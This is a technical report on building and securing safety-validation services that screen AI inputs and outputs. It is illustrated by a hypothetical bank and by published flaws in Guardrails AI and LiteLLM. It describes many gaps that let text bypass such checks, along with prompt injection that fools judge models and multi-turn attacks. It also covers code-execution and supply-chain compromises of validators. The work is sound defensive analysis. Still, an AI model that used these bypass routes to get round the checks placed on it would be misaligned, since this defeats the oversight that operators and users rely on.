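# Separate safety-validation services for AI systems: how to design them and how to secure the validator itself

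## What a safety-validation service does and why attackers would target it

A safety-validation service is a separate program that checks the text going into or coming out of an AI system and returns a verdict, such as allow or block. Vendors usually call it a guardrail, but this report uses the more neutral word validator. The AI model or application it checks is the protected system. A validator is useful because a model's own safety training sometimes fails, and because a business has rules that the model's maker doesn't know about. The ride-hailing company Uber runs a validator in front of its customer-facing assistants. It is meant to stop cases such as someone talking a ride-booking assistant into giving medical advice (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026, *Persona Guardrail*).

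Because the validator is separate, one installation can serve many applications. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a central validator that Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, runs for public-service chatbots. Any improvement to the validator reaches every chatbot, but so does any weakness in it.

A hypothetical bank's support assistant sends 2,000,000 texts a day to a validator, counting both customers' messages and the assistant's replies. One text in 1,000 is harmful, such as a customer's request for someone else's account details or a reply that discloses them. That makes 2,000 harmful texts a day and 1,998,000 harmless ones. The validator receives an average of 23 texts a second, with more at midday and fewer at night.

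### One request, from question to answer

A customer (the end user) types a question, and the bank's application (the caller) sends it to the validator. The customer may be honest or hostile, but the validator has to treat both alike because it receives only the text.

The validator checks the text against its policy, which consists of rules, categories and thresholds. In Microsoft's service, for example, an operator sets a separate minimum severity (low, medium or high) for flagging hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. The validator then returns a verdict of allow, block, or allow with changes, such as masking a card number.

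A verdict has no effect until some component, called the enforcement point, acts on it by forwarding the text or holding it back. The enforcement point may be a few lines in the caller's own code, or it may sit in a gateway, a server through which an organisation routes all its calls to AI models. The service described in NVIDIA's *About Guardrails* runs the checks and also passes the request to the model through a gateway, so the caller needs only one address. Microsoft lets operators choose between blocking flagged content and only annotating it. Annotated text is still forwarded, with a label attached, so harmful text gets through if nobody has written code to act on the label.

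If the verdict is allow, the model answers the question, and the service then checks the answer in the same way. *Guardrailing large language models with TrustyAI Guardrails Orchestrator* (Misiura, Xu and Dahlem, 2025) describes both checks in software from Red Hat. A coordinating program sends the user's text to one or more detectors, each a small server that looks for one kind of problem. If a detector finds hateful language, the user gets a warning and the model never receives the text. Otherwise the model answers, the detectors examine the answer, and the user sees either the answer or a different warning.

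*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey with experiments on 13 guardrail configurations, found that the same detection model adds more delay when it checks answers than when it checks questions, because it must wait for the protected model to finish writing. If a check on the question blocks it, the protected model doesn't have to run at all. But a check on the answer can also take the question into account, which helps with innocent requests that sound alarming. One guard model, WildGuard, wrongly flagged more than 10% of such requests when it had only the question, and fewer than 5% when it had both.

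Many assistants are now agents, meaning AI systems that can also take actions through tools, such as looking up a balance or starting a transfer. Microsoft offers two further checks for agents, both still in preview. One examines what the agent is about to send to a tool, and the other examines what the tool returns. Uber's validator examines the user's message and the final reply but, according to Pal and colleagues, not the actions in between.

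Sometimes the validator returns no verdict because it is down, too slow, or unable to handle the text. Software that records this unchecked content as "no problem found" can't distinguish it from content that was checked and allowed. In ordinary operation, Uber's validator rejects the 2.1% of production prompts that exceed its length limit before any model processes them. At the bank's volume, the same share would be 42,000 unchecked texts a day.

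### Rules, classifiers and judges

Validators decide in three main ways, and most products combine them.

Fixed rules match text against predefined patterns. Red Hat's rule-based detectors use them to find social security numbers, credit card numbers and email addresses. Rules take almost no time to run. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), a set of tests on AI systems that control simulated robots, a purely rule-based validator added 0.00 seconds per task. The same text always gets the same result, and a reviewer can read the rule that produced it. But a rule catches only what its author anticipated, and rephrasing a hostile request usually stops it from matching the pattern.

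A trained classifier is a statistical model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text into categories. It catches some phrasings that no rule lists, though how many depends heavily on the test. Le and colleagues tried two small classifiers on 770 harmless messages from Singapore's public chatbots and 159 attacks generated by an automated process. Each classifier needed about 0.04 seconds per prompt. One caught 25 of the attacks and the other caught 63.

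A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that reads a plain-language policy and a text, then decides whether the text breaks the policy. The judge that GovTech put into service caught 138 of the same 159 attacks and wrongly flagged 30 of the 770 harmless prompts. It took 1.52 seconds per prompt, and the slowest judge in the comparison took 5.88. These times are only roughly comparable with the classifiers' because the classifiers ran on a laptop chip and the judges mostly on remote servers. If the bank used GovTech's judge to check both the question and the reply, the customer would wait about three seconds longer. At 23 texts a second, about 35 judge calls would be open at any moment, compared with one for the classifier. Designs that call a model several times for each decision are slower still, and added between 7.6 and 22.8 seconds per task in the robot tests.

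The gap in speed is closing, however. Pal and colleagues wanted nine in ten calls to finish within 100 milliseconds, but models hosted by outside companies could not do this consistently because of network and serving overhead. They instead run an openly available language model on their own hardware. The model answers with a single word, and about 93% of each prompt is the same block of instructions and policy, which the server processes once and reuses. At loads between 5 and 50 calls a second on one accelerator chip, the median delay was between 19 and 25 milliseconds, and nine in ten calls finished within about 61 milliseconds. The bank's average of 23 calls a second is within that range, but some calls may miss the 100-millisecond limit in its busy hours, since the slowest 1% took longer than that at 30 calls a second and above.

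Judges that reason before deciding have become faster too. *RealGuard* (2026) reports a guard model that takes 57 milliseconds, where an earlier reasoning model of the same size took 792, and detects harmful requests slightly better. A classifier can take longer than its typical time. One of those in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) had a median of 41 milliseconds, but the slowest 1% of requests, which would be 20,000 texts a day at the bank, took 326 milliseconds or more.

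A language-model judge understands language better than a classifier, but it is built to follow instructions, so instructions in the text it assesses can deceive it. The news site The Record gives the example of a job application with a hidden sentence telling the system to approve the candidate. Classifiers are not built to follow instructions. The one in *GuardNet* (2026) maps text to a score and lacks the component that language models use to generate words, so a command in the text is much less likely to affect it. It also ran about 400 times faster than language models on the same ordinary processor, taking roughly 50 milliseconds, although two of those language models scored higher on detection.

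### Why the validator attracts attackers

A validator has to process hostile text in order to detect it, whereas most internal services receive well-formed requests from other internal services. Anyone who can type into the bank's chat window can send any characters they like to the validator's code, including the parts that decode, split and measure the text before any check begins.

A validator also receives sensitive text. To detect card numbers, it has to receive them, and a bank's validator may also receive what customers write about debts, divorces and fraud. Validators often hold credentials too, the secret keys a program uses to prove its identity to another program. A validator that calls a hosted model as its judge needs a key for that model, and one that forwards requests may hold keys for every model it forwards them to.

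Other programs also rely on the validator's verdict. The bank's application sends text to the validator because it cannot distinguish harmful text from harmless text itself, so it cannot detect a wrong answer.

An attacker may accordingly want any of five things from it:

1. A false verdict. Harmful text then reaches the model, or a customer, with the status of checked text, and nothing further along the path looks at it again. Deceiving the validator can be enough for this: Wang and colleagues found that most of the guardrails they tested failed against attackers who spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation.
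2. The policy. Someone who knows the categories and thresholds can rework a text in private until it should pass, and needs to send it only once. Theft is one way to get the policy. Patient questioning is another, if the validator acts as an oracle, which is the security engineer's word for a system whose answers, errors included, let an outsider learn something it was meant to hide.
3. The stored content. Validators keep text for debugging and for improving the policy, and Pal and colleagues, who keep only a restricted sample, still keep some. A thief would get private messages from many customers in one place.
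4. The credentials. With the validator's keys an attacker can run up bills on the bank's model accounts, or enter other systems that accept the same keys.
5. An outage. Each hour without the validator affects about 83,000 of the bank's texts, and the bank must either let them through unchecked (failing open) or stop them all (failing closed).

These aims require different levels of access. A customer with a chat window can try to get a false verdict or overload the service. Reading the policy directly, or changing it, normally requires access to the administrative interface, where staff change policies, keys and settings. A flaw in the validator's own code can make all five aims easier to achieve, and attackers have compromised real validators through such flaws.

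### The reference monitor

Computer security had a standard for components of this kind long before language models existed. In 1972 a panel working for the United States Air Force considered how people with different security clearances could share one computer. Until then, defenders had concentrated on keeping outsiders away. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), addressed the malicious user, who is authorized to use the system and abuses it from within. A hostile customer using the bank's chat window is in the same position.

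Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do, and refuses anything that is not on the list. The mechanism that carries this out must meet three conditions:

- Every attempt must go through it. If some programs may skip the check, then those programs have become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two conditions themselves.
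- Nobody may be able to tamper with it, since a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely. Without that, nobody can know whether it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

Anderson applied the conditions to Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, and it failed all of them. Most of the system ran in a mode that suspended the memory checks. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. It was not tamperproof either, since testers had already broken into it several times.

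The third condition is the hardest for a language-model judge to meet. The model that Uber chose is small by current standards, but it has about 30 billion parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. That is at least 100,000 times the number of instructions in GCOS. Parameters and instructions are different things, but the comparison if anything understates how much harder the model is to analyze, since programmers wrote the instructions for a purpose and could explain them. Testing can't fully make up for this difficulty. Le and colleagues set their judges to the least random setting available and still found that the same text could receive different verdicts on different runs, so passing a test doesn't guarantee that a judge will give the same verdict on the same text later.

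The condition about tampering is also weakened, though less obviously, because an attacker who cannot change the judge's code or parameters may still steer it through the text it reads. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, applied Anderson's conditions to coding agents. They found that rules written into an agent's own instructions met none of the three, and that a separate model that decided on permissions still received text controlled by the agent under supervision. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that anyone can remove this weakness. A "confused deputy" is a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them, and a judge that can grant the verdict "allow" could be tricked in this way. Programmers can normally repair the fault, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls language models "inherently confusable"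 and advises builders to reduce the risk and limit the damage.

The first condition, that every text reaches the validator, depends on where the bank places the validator, whatever kind of check it runs. Even a perfectly accurate validator fails if texts can bypass it.

A validator can meet Anderson's requirements by leaving out language models. The monitor in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) checks every tool call an agent makes, uses no model to decide, and computes its result from a single string of text, so anyone can replay a past decision and get the same answer. This limits the monitor to narrower questions, such as whether an agent may write to a certain resource, which has a definite answer that somebody can put on a list, as in 1972. There is often no definite answer to whether a customer's message is harmful, and no list of permitted sentences would be long enough to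 cover every acceptable message.

The bank can instead treat the judge's output as fallible and put a short, ordinary program around the judge. The program loads the right policy, sets a time limit, accepts only the words "allow" and "block", and records any other result as unchecked. Engineers can read all of that program and test it thoroughly, and they can prevent the judge from accessing the keys and the stored text. The judge will still misread some of the 2,000 harmful texts each day, and the program can't detect those errors.

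## Where to place the validator so that nothing goes around it

The bank's engineers can run the validator as a library, which is code inside the support application, or as a separate process on the same machine. They can also build it into the bank's gateway, or have the application call a remote service run by another team or company. Many installations combine these options. For example, LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, can send each text to Google's remote validator, Model Armor, and act on the result.

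| Placement | Who can get around it | What an attacker gains by compromising it | Delay on top of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | Any other program that can call the model, and any part of the application whose author left out the check | Everything the application can reach, including customer records | None |
| Process beside the application | The same, unless network rules force all model traffic through the process | One application's texts and the validator's own keys | Usually under a millisecond |
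| Gateway | Anyone with a model's address and a key that the model accepts | Every application's texts and the keys to every model | Usually a few milliseconds |
| Remote service | Any caller that skips the check or ignores the verdict | Every caller's texts, and the key to a hosted judge if there is one | A network round trip per check, from a few milliseconds to over 100 between continents |

The delay in the last column matters mainly for fast checks. A five-millisecond network trip would make a fixed-rule check take many times longer, but it would be negligible next to the time the slower language-model judges take.

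A library covers only the places where a developer has put it. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets agents pass work to one another. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, the input check runs only for the first agent in the chain, and the output check runs only for the agent that writes the final reply. If the bank's support agent hands a customer to a mortgage agent, the input check doesn't run again.

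Red Hat's orchestrator, the coordinating program described earlier, uses separate servers for its model-based detectors. Misiura and colleagues explain that its pattern-matching detectors can instead run beside it in the same pod, a group of programs that share a machine and a network address. Red Hat also distributes NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Deploying NeMo Guardrails* compares it with the orchestrator and shows that NeMo can run an operator's custom checks as functions inside its own server. If an attacker exploits a flaw in one of those functions, the break-in can expose whatever the server holds, including the token it uses to call the model, whereas a flaw in a separate detector exposes the texts sent to that detector.

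### The case for separation, and the case against

A separate validator can have fewer permissions than the application. In Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, the validator gets its own account, which can view but not change the resources in one section of the cluster. The example token for that account lasts two weeks. The example token in Red Hat's other guide lasts a year, so a thief could use it for much longer.

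A separate service is also easier to update than a library. When the bank's security team writes a rule against a new kind of fraud, the service can apply it to every application the same day, whereas with a library each team has to release a new version first. The service can also keep its own log of verdicts, which an attacker who has taken over the support application can't edit.

However, every check now depends on a network and on the provider's capacity. Google Cloud sets a default limit of 1,200 Model Armor requests a minute for each project. The bank's 2,000,000 texts a day come to about 1,390 a minute, so it would exceed the default at its average load. Google advises customers to request 20–30% more than their expected peak. If the bank's midday traffic is twice its average, it would need to request a limit of roughly 3,300 to 3,600 a minute.

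A separate validator also creates a second copy of customers' text, at least in memory and often on disk. Red Hat's performance-tracing example records the full text of requests and responses, although the accompanying advice is to turn that off in production. The copy may also leave the organisation. Aleph Alpha's *Guardrails*, the documentation for the German AI company's validator, describes one classifier that runs on an outside host and receives text only after an operator enables it in two places. The validator is also one more system with an address, keys and software to patch, and the attackers' five aims apply to it.

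These drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits for an organisation with one small application and only fixed rules to enforce, and a library is the better choice there. The bank has many applications and expects hostile customers, so it should enforce checks at the gateway and run the validator as a separate service behind it, without any keys to the protected models. The bank can set the models to accept calls only from the gateway, which makes the check compulsory, as Anderson's first condition requires. A library or a remote service on its own relies on every caller to run the check.

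### Detecting is not blocking

Google sells Model Armor in both forms. When an application calls it directly, Model Armor works as a detector. It returns its findings, and the application's own code must stop the text. Google has also built Model Armor into several of its products, where it can stop text without any change to the application.

The built-in form covers less than the direct service. The direct service accepts text, documents and images, and works with any model. The version inside Google's platform for running its Gemini models handles only text and only answers that arrive whole. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, it protects only one method of calling those models. The command that turns it on for a whole project starts it in a mode that only records violations, and the operator must run a second command to make it block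 them. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting this way so that staff can see how many harmless texts a policy would stop. This is sensible for a trial, but if a bank forgets the second command, its validator will log 2,000 harmful texts a day without blocking any of them.

Red Hat's version of NeMo Guardrails offers both forms in one service. One endpoint only returns a verdict, while the other also calls the model and withholds any question or answer that fails validation.

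Callers that enforce results themselves must also handle results that are neither yes nor no. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list one called "SKIP_DETECTION". For most filters, Model Armor returns it when a text is longer than the filter's limit and the filter has found nothing harmful. A caller that blocks only on a match would forward that text, even though it should count as unchecked. It is safer to forward text only on an explicit "allow".

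### Ways around the validator

#### Direct calls to the model

NVIDIA tells developers to point their application at the NeMo service's address instead of the model's. This protects applications that follow the instruction, but a developer testing a new feature, or an intruder who finds an old key in a configuration file, can still call the model directly without any check. The bank can prevent this by giving model keys only to the gateway, cancelling the old ones, and setting network rules so that the models accept connections only from the gateway. For a model hosted by another company, the bank has to rely mainly on restricting the keys, since it doesn't control that company's network.

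The gateway itself may offer routes that skip some checks. Many model providers accept batch jobs, in which a customer uploads a file with thousands of requests and collects the answers later. LiteLLM checks each record in such a file at upload, removes the ones that fail, and forwards the rest unchanged. But LiteLLM's *Batch API Guardrails* states that checks attached to a single model deployment don't run on batch records. Neither do checks meant only for answers, because no answers exist yet at upload. If the bank summarised its complaints overnight in a batch job, someone would have to check the summaries separately. TrueFoundry's gateway runs no checks on speech or real-time requests, according to its *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*.

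#### Checks that run alongside the model

To save time, some products start the model before they finish checking the question. TrueFoundry does this and cancels the model's work if the check fails. The risk is small for a chatbot that only writes text, provided the customer never sees the cancelled answer. Any masking must still come first, because the model receives the text even if its answer is later cancelled. TrueFoundry finishes masking before it calls the model.

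Parallel checking is more dangerous when an agent can act, because nobody can cancel a transfer that has already gone out. OpenAI's agent toolkit runs checks in parallel by default, and OpenAI warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check fails. GovTech's judge takes about a second and a half per prompt, which is long enough for an agent to start a payment. OpenAI's toolkit can also make the model wait for the check, and the bank should use that setting for any agent that can move money. TrueFoundry reduces the danger in another way, by always completing its tool checks before the tool runs.

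#### Streamed answers

Chat applications usually stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it. The validator then has to either check fragments or wait until the answer is complete.

NeMo Guardrails divides the answer into chunks of 200 tokens, or roughly 800 characters. By default, the customer receives each chunk before the check on it runs, according to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*. A failed check ends the stream with an error, but by then the customer has already received the offending text, which could be another customer's account number.

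A vendor might choose that default because it is faster. In measurements reported in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*, the first token arrived after an average of 0.55 seconds with streaming that shows text before checking it, and 3.68 seconds without streaming. NeMo can also check each chunk before releasing it, which keeps blocked text off the screen but adds the time of one check per chunk. Even then, the check covers only the new chunk and the last 50 tokens of the previous one, so it may miss a problem that is apparent only from the whole answer.

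Other vendors handle streaming differently. TrueFoundry skips its output checks when an answer is streamed. OpenAI's separate guardrails library waits for all checks by default, and OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes streaming as the faster, less safe option. Aleph Alpha rejects a streaming request before the model runs, unless the application's policy explicitly accepts the risk that flagged text reaches the reader. If it does, the service checks each part as it is completed and then the whole answer, and withholds the final "completed" message until the last verdict arrives. Of these designs, Aleph Alpha's is the hardest to misconfigure, because somebody has to write the exception into the policy. For the bank, checking before release is worth the delay because a single line can disclose an account.

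#### Tool calls with no check

Checks on the customer's question and the final reply don't cover what an agent exchanges with its tools. Aleph Alpha's service has no checkpoint for tool output. If an operator adds one to the policy, the service won't load the policy, so the operator at least won't be misled into thinking that tool output is checked.

OpenAI's toolkit checks tools only if a developer has written them as ordinary functions. OpenAI notes that hosted tools, built-in tools for running commands and controlling a computer, and handovers between agents bypass these checks. The built-in command tool can do more damage than most functions a developer would write.

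In Microsoft's service, configuration can create the gap. A policy assigned to an agent replaces the underlying model's policy instead of adding to it. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose policy checks for violence in the user's messages and the final reply but has no rule for tools. The service then doesn't scan tool calls or tool responses for violence, even if the model's policy would have required it.

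A gateway for tool traffic can close much of this gap. Several vendors now build one around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Red Hat's version applies one set of rules to every agent that uses the gateway, but it's still a preview and not recommended for production. OpenAI advises developers to put the check next to the tool that has the side effect. At the bank, this would mean a check directly in front of the payment system, where it would apply to every agent, including any built later.

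### Content the validator cannot read

Content can pass through the validator without being checked. Model Armor doesn't decode encoded text, and it can't process audio, video or images embedded in documents. It also checks each message without the earlier conversation, which leaves it exposed to multi-turn attacks.

Some gateways send the validator only part of the conversation. Kong, another gateway vendor, has a plugin for Model Armor that submits only the last chat message by default, according to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*. TrueFoundry submits the whole conversation except the system prompt, which contains the application's standing instructions to the model. If the bank's application copied a customer's notes into the system prompt, TrueFoundry's built-in checks would not examine those notes.

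Attachments are harder still, and LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor* sets out in unusual detail what the gateway does with them. Since version 1.92.0, LiteLLM has sent attached PDF, Word, Excel, PowerPoint, CSV and plain text files to Model Armor along with the message. Some attachments it cannot send. Model Armor accepts documents of up to 4 MB, and a request may also contain only a reference to a file, such as a web address or a storage identifier, in which case LiteLLM never has the file's bytes. Two settings change what happens to these:

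| Attachment | Default | Errors set to let requests through (`fail_on_error: false`) | Exception for references (`skip_unscannable_attachments: true`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document over 4 MB | Refuses the request | Forwards it unscanned | Refuses the request |
| Reference without bytes | Refuses the request | Forwards it unscanned | Forwards it unscanned |
| Image | Forwards it unscanned | Forwards it unscanned | Forwards it unscanned |

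The defaults for documents are strict, but operators have a reason to loosen them. Google's platform recommends attaching files by reference, so a team that follows this recommendation will have its requests refused and look for a setting that allows them. The narrower of the two settings is much better because it still refuses oversized documents and still blocks requests when Model Armor returns an error. The broader one also lets requests through during an outage, which a team trying to fix an attachment problem may not intend.

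Images pass unscreened in every column. Model Armor can screen a JPEG, PNG or BMP image if an application submits it directly, one at a time and without text. But LiteLLM uses a different function of the service, which doesn't accept images. A bank that read only Google's description could reasonably believe that it had image screening, while a customer's photograph of a letter containing instructions to the assistant went straight to the model.

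The remedy is a list of permitted types at the enforcement point. If the validator can read PDF files and plain text up to 4 MB, the gateway accepts those and refuses everything else, including types that don't exist yet. Aleph Alpha's service comes close to this for images. If a request contains images but the policy has no image check, the service treats that as a failure and blocks the request by default. It also blocks any request with images that the image check has no way to fetch, whatever the settings.

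### Tying a verdict to the exact text

A validator may check one text while the model receives another. Programmers call the general problem "time of check to time of use." A program checks something, which then changes, and the program acts on the changed version as though it had been checked.

Even without an attacker, an application may trim a long conversation, add search results or convert characters between the check and the model. Red Hat warns that the NeMo endpoint that checks text and calls the model is "not a transparent proxy", because it may modify, drop or overwrite parts of the request and the response. For applications that need their text unchanged, Red Hat suggests calling the validator and the model separately. This prevents NeMo from altering the text, but the application can still change it between the two calls.

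References to files have the same weakness. Suppose the bank downloaded a linked document and checked it before forwarding the link. The model's provider would then download the document again, and whoever controls the web address could have replaced the file between the two downloads. The bank should forward the copy it checked rather than the link.

The simplest protection is a single gateway that holds the text in memory, sends a copy to the validator, and forwards exactly the bytes it holds. This isn't possible when the verdict has to pass through another program, such as an application that gets the verdict and then presents it to the payment system. The verdict then needs to identify the text it belongs to, which a hash function can make possible. The function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character produces a completely different one. Nobody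 has published a way to find two texts with the same fingerprint under a standard function such as SHA-256.

In the bank's case, a customer asks the assistant to move $250 from a savings account to a current account, and the agent proposes a call to the payment tool:

1. At 14:03:07 the application writes the proposed transfer as one line of text, with the tool's name, the amount and both account numbers, and sends it to the validator.
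2. The validator computes the hash of the bytes exactly as they arrived, before decoding anything. It then checks the transfer against the policy and reaches the verdict "allow".
3. At 14:03:09 the validator returns a short record containing the verdict, the hash, the type of check, the version of the policy, a random number for one use only, and an expiry time of 14:03:39. It signs the record with a key that the application doesn't have.
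4. The application passes the line and the record to the enforcement point in front of the payment system. The enforcement point verifies the signature, the type of check and the time, and makes sure that the random number is new. Then it hashes the line it has received and compares the result with the hash in the record. They match, so it forwards those same bytes.

If a fault or an intruder in the application changes 250 to 2500 after step 3, the line's hash changes too. The enforcement point then treats the transfer as unchecked and refuses it.

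Each of the other fields prevents a particular misuse. Without the signature, an intruder could compute the hash of any text and write a false "allow" beside it. Without the one-use number, the application could present the same record twice within the 30 seconds and move the $250 twice. The expiry time limits how long a verdict stays valid after the policy or the circumstances have changed. The expiry time matters most when a person must approve an action. OpenAI's toolkit can store a paused task and resume it when the approval arrives, perhaps hours later, and by then the enforcement point should require a new check. OpenAI also advises giving the reviewer the exact proposed action, and the bank could bind the reviewer's approval to a hash in the same way.

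If the verdict is "allow with changes", the hash must cover the changed text. Otherwise the application could present the original, with the card number still in it, and the enforcement point would accept it. The application must also send the line exactly as it received it from the validator, since even reordering fields or adding a space changes the hash. Harmless reformatting will therefore cause refusals, which developers will find irritating at first, but the enforcement point cannot reliably tell harmless changes from harmful ones.

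An intruder who controls the application can also submit the $2500 transfer to the validator as a new request. If the policy allows transfers of that size, the validator will issue a valid record for it. The hash proves that the validator approved this exact transfer, but not that the customer asked for it, so for large amounts the bank should have the customer confirm the transfer on a screen that the agent doesn't control.

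## Securing the validator's code and its supply chain

The signature on a verdict proves only that someone used the validator's key. An attacker who can run code inside the validator can sign an "allow" for any transfer, read every text it receives, and copy the keys the service holds. Published cases show two ways to get code in. Some validators run material they should only read, and some attackers have put malicious code into packages that operators then install.

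Most of the evidence concerns two open-source products. Guardrails AI is a Python framework for assembling checks from ready-made and custom parts. LiteLLM, the gateway described earlier, can also run checks that its users write. Most of the flaws have a CVE number, an identifier in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

### Features that ran what they should have read

#### Specification files

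Guardrails AI lets developers describe their checks in a specification file. The framework evaluated some of the file's settings as Python expressions, so loading a crafted file could run any Python code in it with the victim's rights (CVE-2024-45858). The attacker needed no account on the victim's machine and only had to get the victim to load the file. HiddenLayer's *Eval on XML parameters allows arbitrary code execution when loading RAIL file* (2024) gives the example of a file recommended on a forum.

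HiddenLayer, the security company that found the flaw, first contacted the vendor on 8 July 2024, and the vendor released a fix on 17 September. OSV's *CVE-2024-45858* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists versions from 0.2.9 onward as vulnerable until the fix in 0.5.10. The design error was using a function made for running programs to read settings.

#### Installation scripts

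Guardrails AI also runs a Hub, a catalogue from which developers install ready-made checks. Each check comes with a manifest, a file that describes the package and can name a script to run after installation. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-31233* (2026), the installer ran that script without proper validation. An attacker who published a malicious check on the Hub could therefore run code on every machine that installed it.

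A script that runs during installation gives developers no chance to read the package first, and it may run on a build machine that holds publishing keys. These risks help justify the severity rating of 9.8 out of 10, even though developers who install a stranger's package will run its code sooner or later anyway. GitLab's entry covers Guardrails AI versions up to 0.6.7 and names no repaired version. Guardrails AI has since reached 0.10.2, but operators cannot infer from the entry that the newer versions are safe.

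#### LiteLLM's test endpoint

A custom check in LiteLLM is a short Python function that receives a text and returns allow, block or a modified text. Administrators can test one by sending the code and a sample text to an endpoint that runs the code on the gateway. LiteLLM tried to make this safe by searching the code for forbidden words, but the security firm X41 D-Sec found that submitted code could get past this filter and run any command on the server (CVE-2026-40217). The design error was relying on a fixed rule to contain hostile code.

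The attacker needs an administrator's credential in the default configuration, according to the maintainers' advisory in OSV's *GHSA-wxxx-gvqv-xp7p* (2026). An administrator normally controls only the gateway, but the flaw also gave control of the server underneath, including the original keys to the model providers. In LiteLLM's standard Docker image (a ready-to-run package of the program and everything it needs), the gateway runs as root, the account with unlimited rights, so the attacker's commands ran as root too.

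The repair took two months. X41 D-Sec's *Guardrail Sandbox Escape in LiteLLM* dates the discovery to 13 February 2026. LiteLLM acknowledged the report five days later and expected a fix by the end of the following week. An urgent reminder bounced on 24 March, the day LiteLLM was dealing with malicious releases of its own package. There was still no patch when X41 D-Sec published on 8 April, at the end of the maximum period of secrecy.

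Version 1.83.10 of LiteLLM was the first to contain the repair, although the text of the maintainers' advisory gives 1.83.11. The advisory's list of affected versions ends at 1.83.9 and marks 1.83.10 as fixed. The release notes in LiteLLM's *v1.83.10* also list the replacement of the old filter with RestrictedPython, a library that permits only a limited subset of Python.

#### The production path

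Before version 1.82.0, LiteLLM's endpoints for creating and updating checks in production did not apply the same protections as its test endpoint, which had a filter. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), an attacker needed permission to create or update checks. But if the operator had never set a master key, LiteLLM's main administrator credential, the gateway could treat any caller as an administrator. An attacker with this access could run code in the gateway's container and read the secrets available there.

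The error was to attach the protection to one entry point instead of to the function that runs the code, so a developer who adds a third entry point has to remember to protect it too. Version 1.82.0 gave the production path the same protection as the test path, but the test path's filter remained defective until 1.83.10, so operators needed 1.83.10 to be safe from both flaws. The severity scores are a poor guide here, because the production flaw scores 4.7 and the test endpoint flaw 8.8, although both can expose the same keys to someone with similar access.

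#### Why an administrator check is not enough

LiteLLM's security posts describe a related flaw (CVE-2026-30623) in which the endpoints for adding and previewing tool servers ran any command they received. Anyone with a valid LiteLLM key could reach these endpoints until the fix restricted them to administrators.

Restricting such features to administrators helps only if the login check works. LiteLLM fixed several flaws in its login checks in 2026. One let attackers bypass the login in installations that had enabled a particular type of access token (CVE-2026-35030). Another, in the code that verifies keys, allowed SQL injection, in which a database treats submitted text as a command (CVE-2026-42208). A third could let callers without credentials use management functions under three specific conditions (CVE-2026-48710). Operators should therefore assume that someone will eventually reach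 the administrator features without permission, and limit what those features can do.

### What attackers did with the test endpoint

The security company Zenity runs honeypots, servers that imitate real ones and record what attackers send. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the imitation test endpoint between 15 April and 24 May 2026. The requests contained 47 different guessed keys, all of them defaults or obvious choices such as the example key in LiteLLM's documentation. Another 64 requests carried no key.

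The honeypots received their first requests on 15 April, the day the fix came out. These were 520 identical, harmless probes that only tested whether the key worked and whether the server ran submitted code. The real attacks came in May, from other addresses. Some tried to read the gateway's keys, and others to run commands on the server. When Zenity replayed captured attacks against a vulnerable version in its lab, one returned a secret that the researchers had planted.

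These numbers count attempts, so they don't show how many real gateways attackers entered. More than nine in ten attempts came from a single burst of probes. The attempts show that attackers were looking for installations that had both the flaw and a default key, and that a random master key would have defeated every guess Zenity recorded.

The timing is harder to interpret, because the attackers may have studied the patch or worked from X41 D-Sec's advisory, which had been public for a week. LiteLLM worries about attackers studying its patches, because AI agents can quickly turn a published patch into an attack. It now distributes patches for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them. This helps organisations with access to the registry, but everyone else receives the patch and the warning at the same time.

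### Malicious releases of trusted packages

An operator can avoid all of these flaws and still install a compromised validator. Python developers usually get packages from PyPI, a public index, and many validators install dozens of these packages. Anyone who can publish a new version of one of them can run code in every validator that installs it.

#### Trivy and the first LiteLLM compromise

Trivy is a widely used program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in its automated build system and stole a privileged access token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March, but some of the old ones still worked, according to its *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Inventive HQ's *CVE-2026-45758* (2026), adds that the attacker could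 have used a still-valid token to copy the new credentials.

On 19 March the attackers published a malicious Trivy release. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for GitHub, the site where many projects store and build their code. Projects set to use an older version then received malicious code. The code stole credentials before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

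LiteLLM was one of the projects that used Trivy. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) attributes the attack on LiteLLM to three causes: its build system fetched Trivy without pinning it to a fixed version, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived publishing credentials. The company believes that the scanner could read those credentials and that the attackers used them to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March. Both versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that ran them. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the official Docker image was not affected because its build used fixed versions of its dependencies.

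#### Guardrails AI 0.10.1

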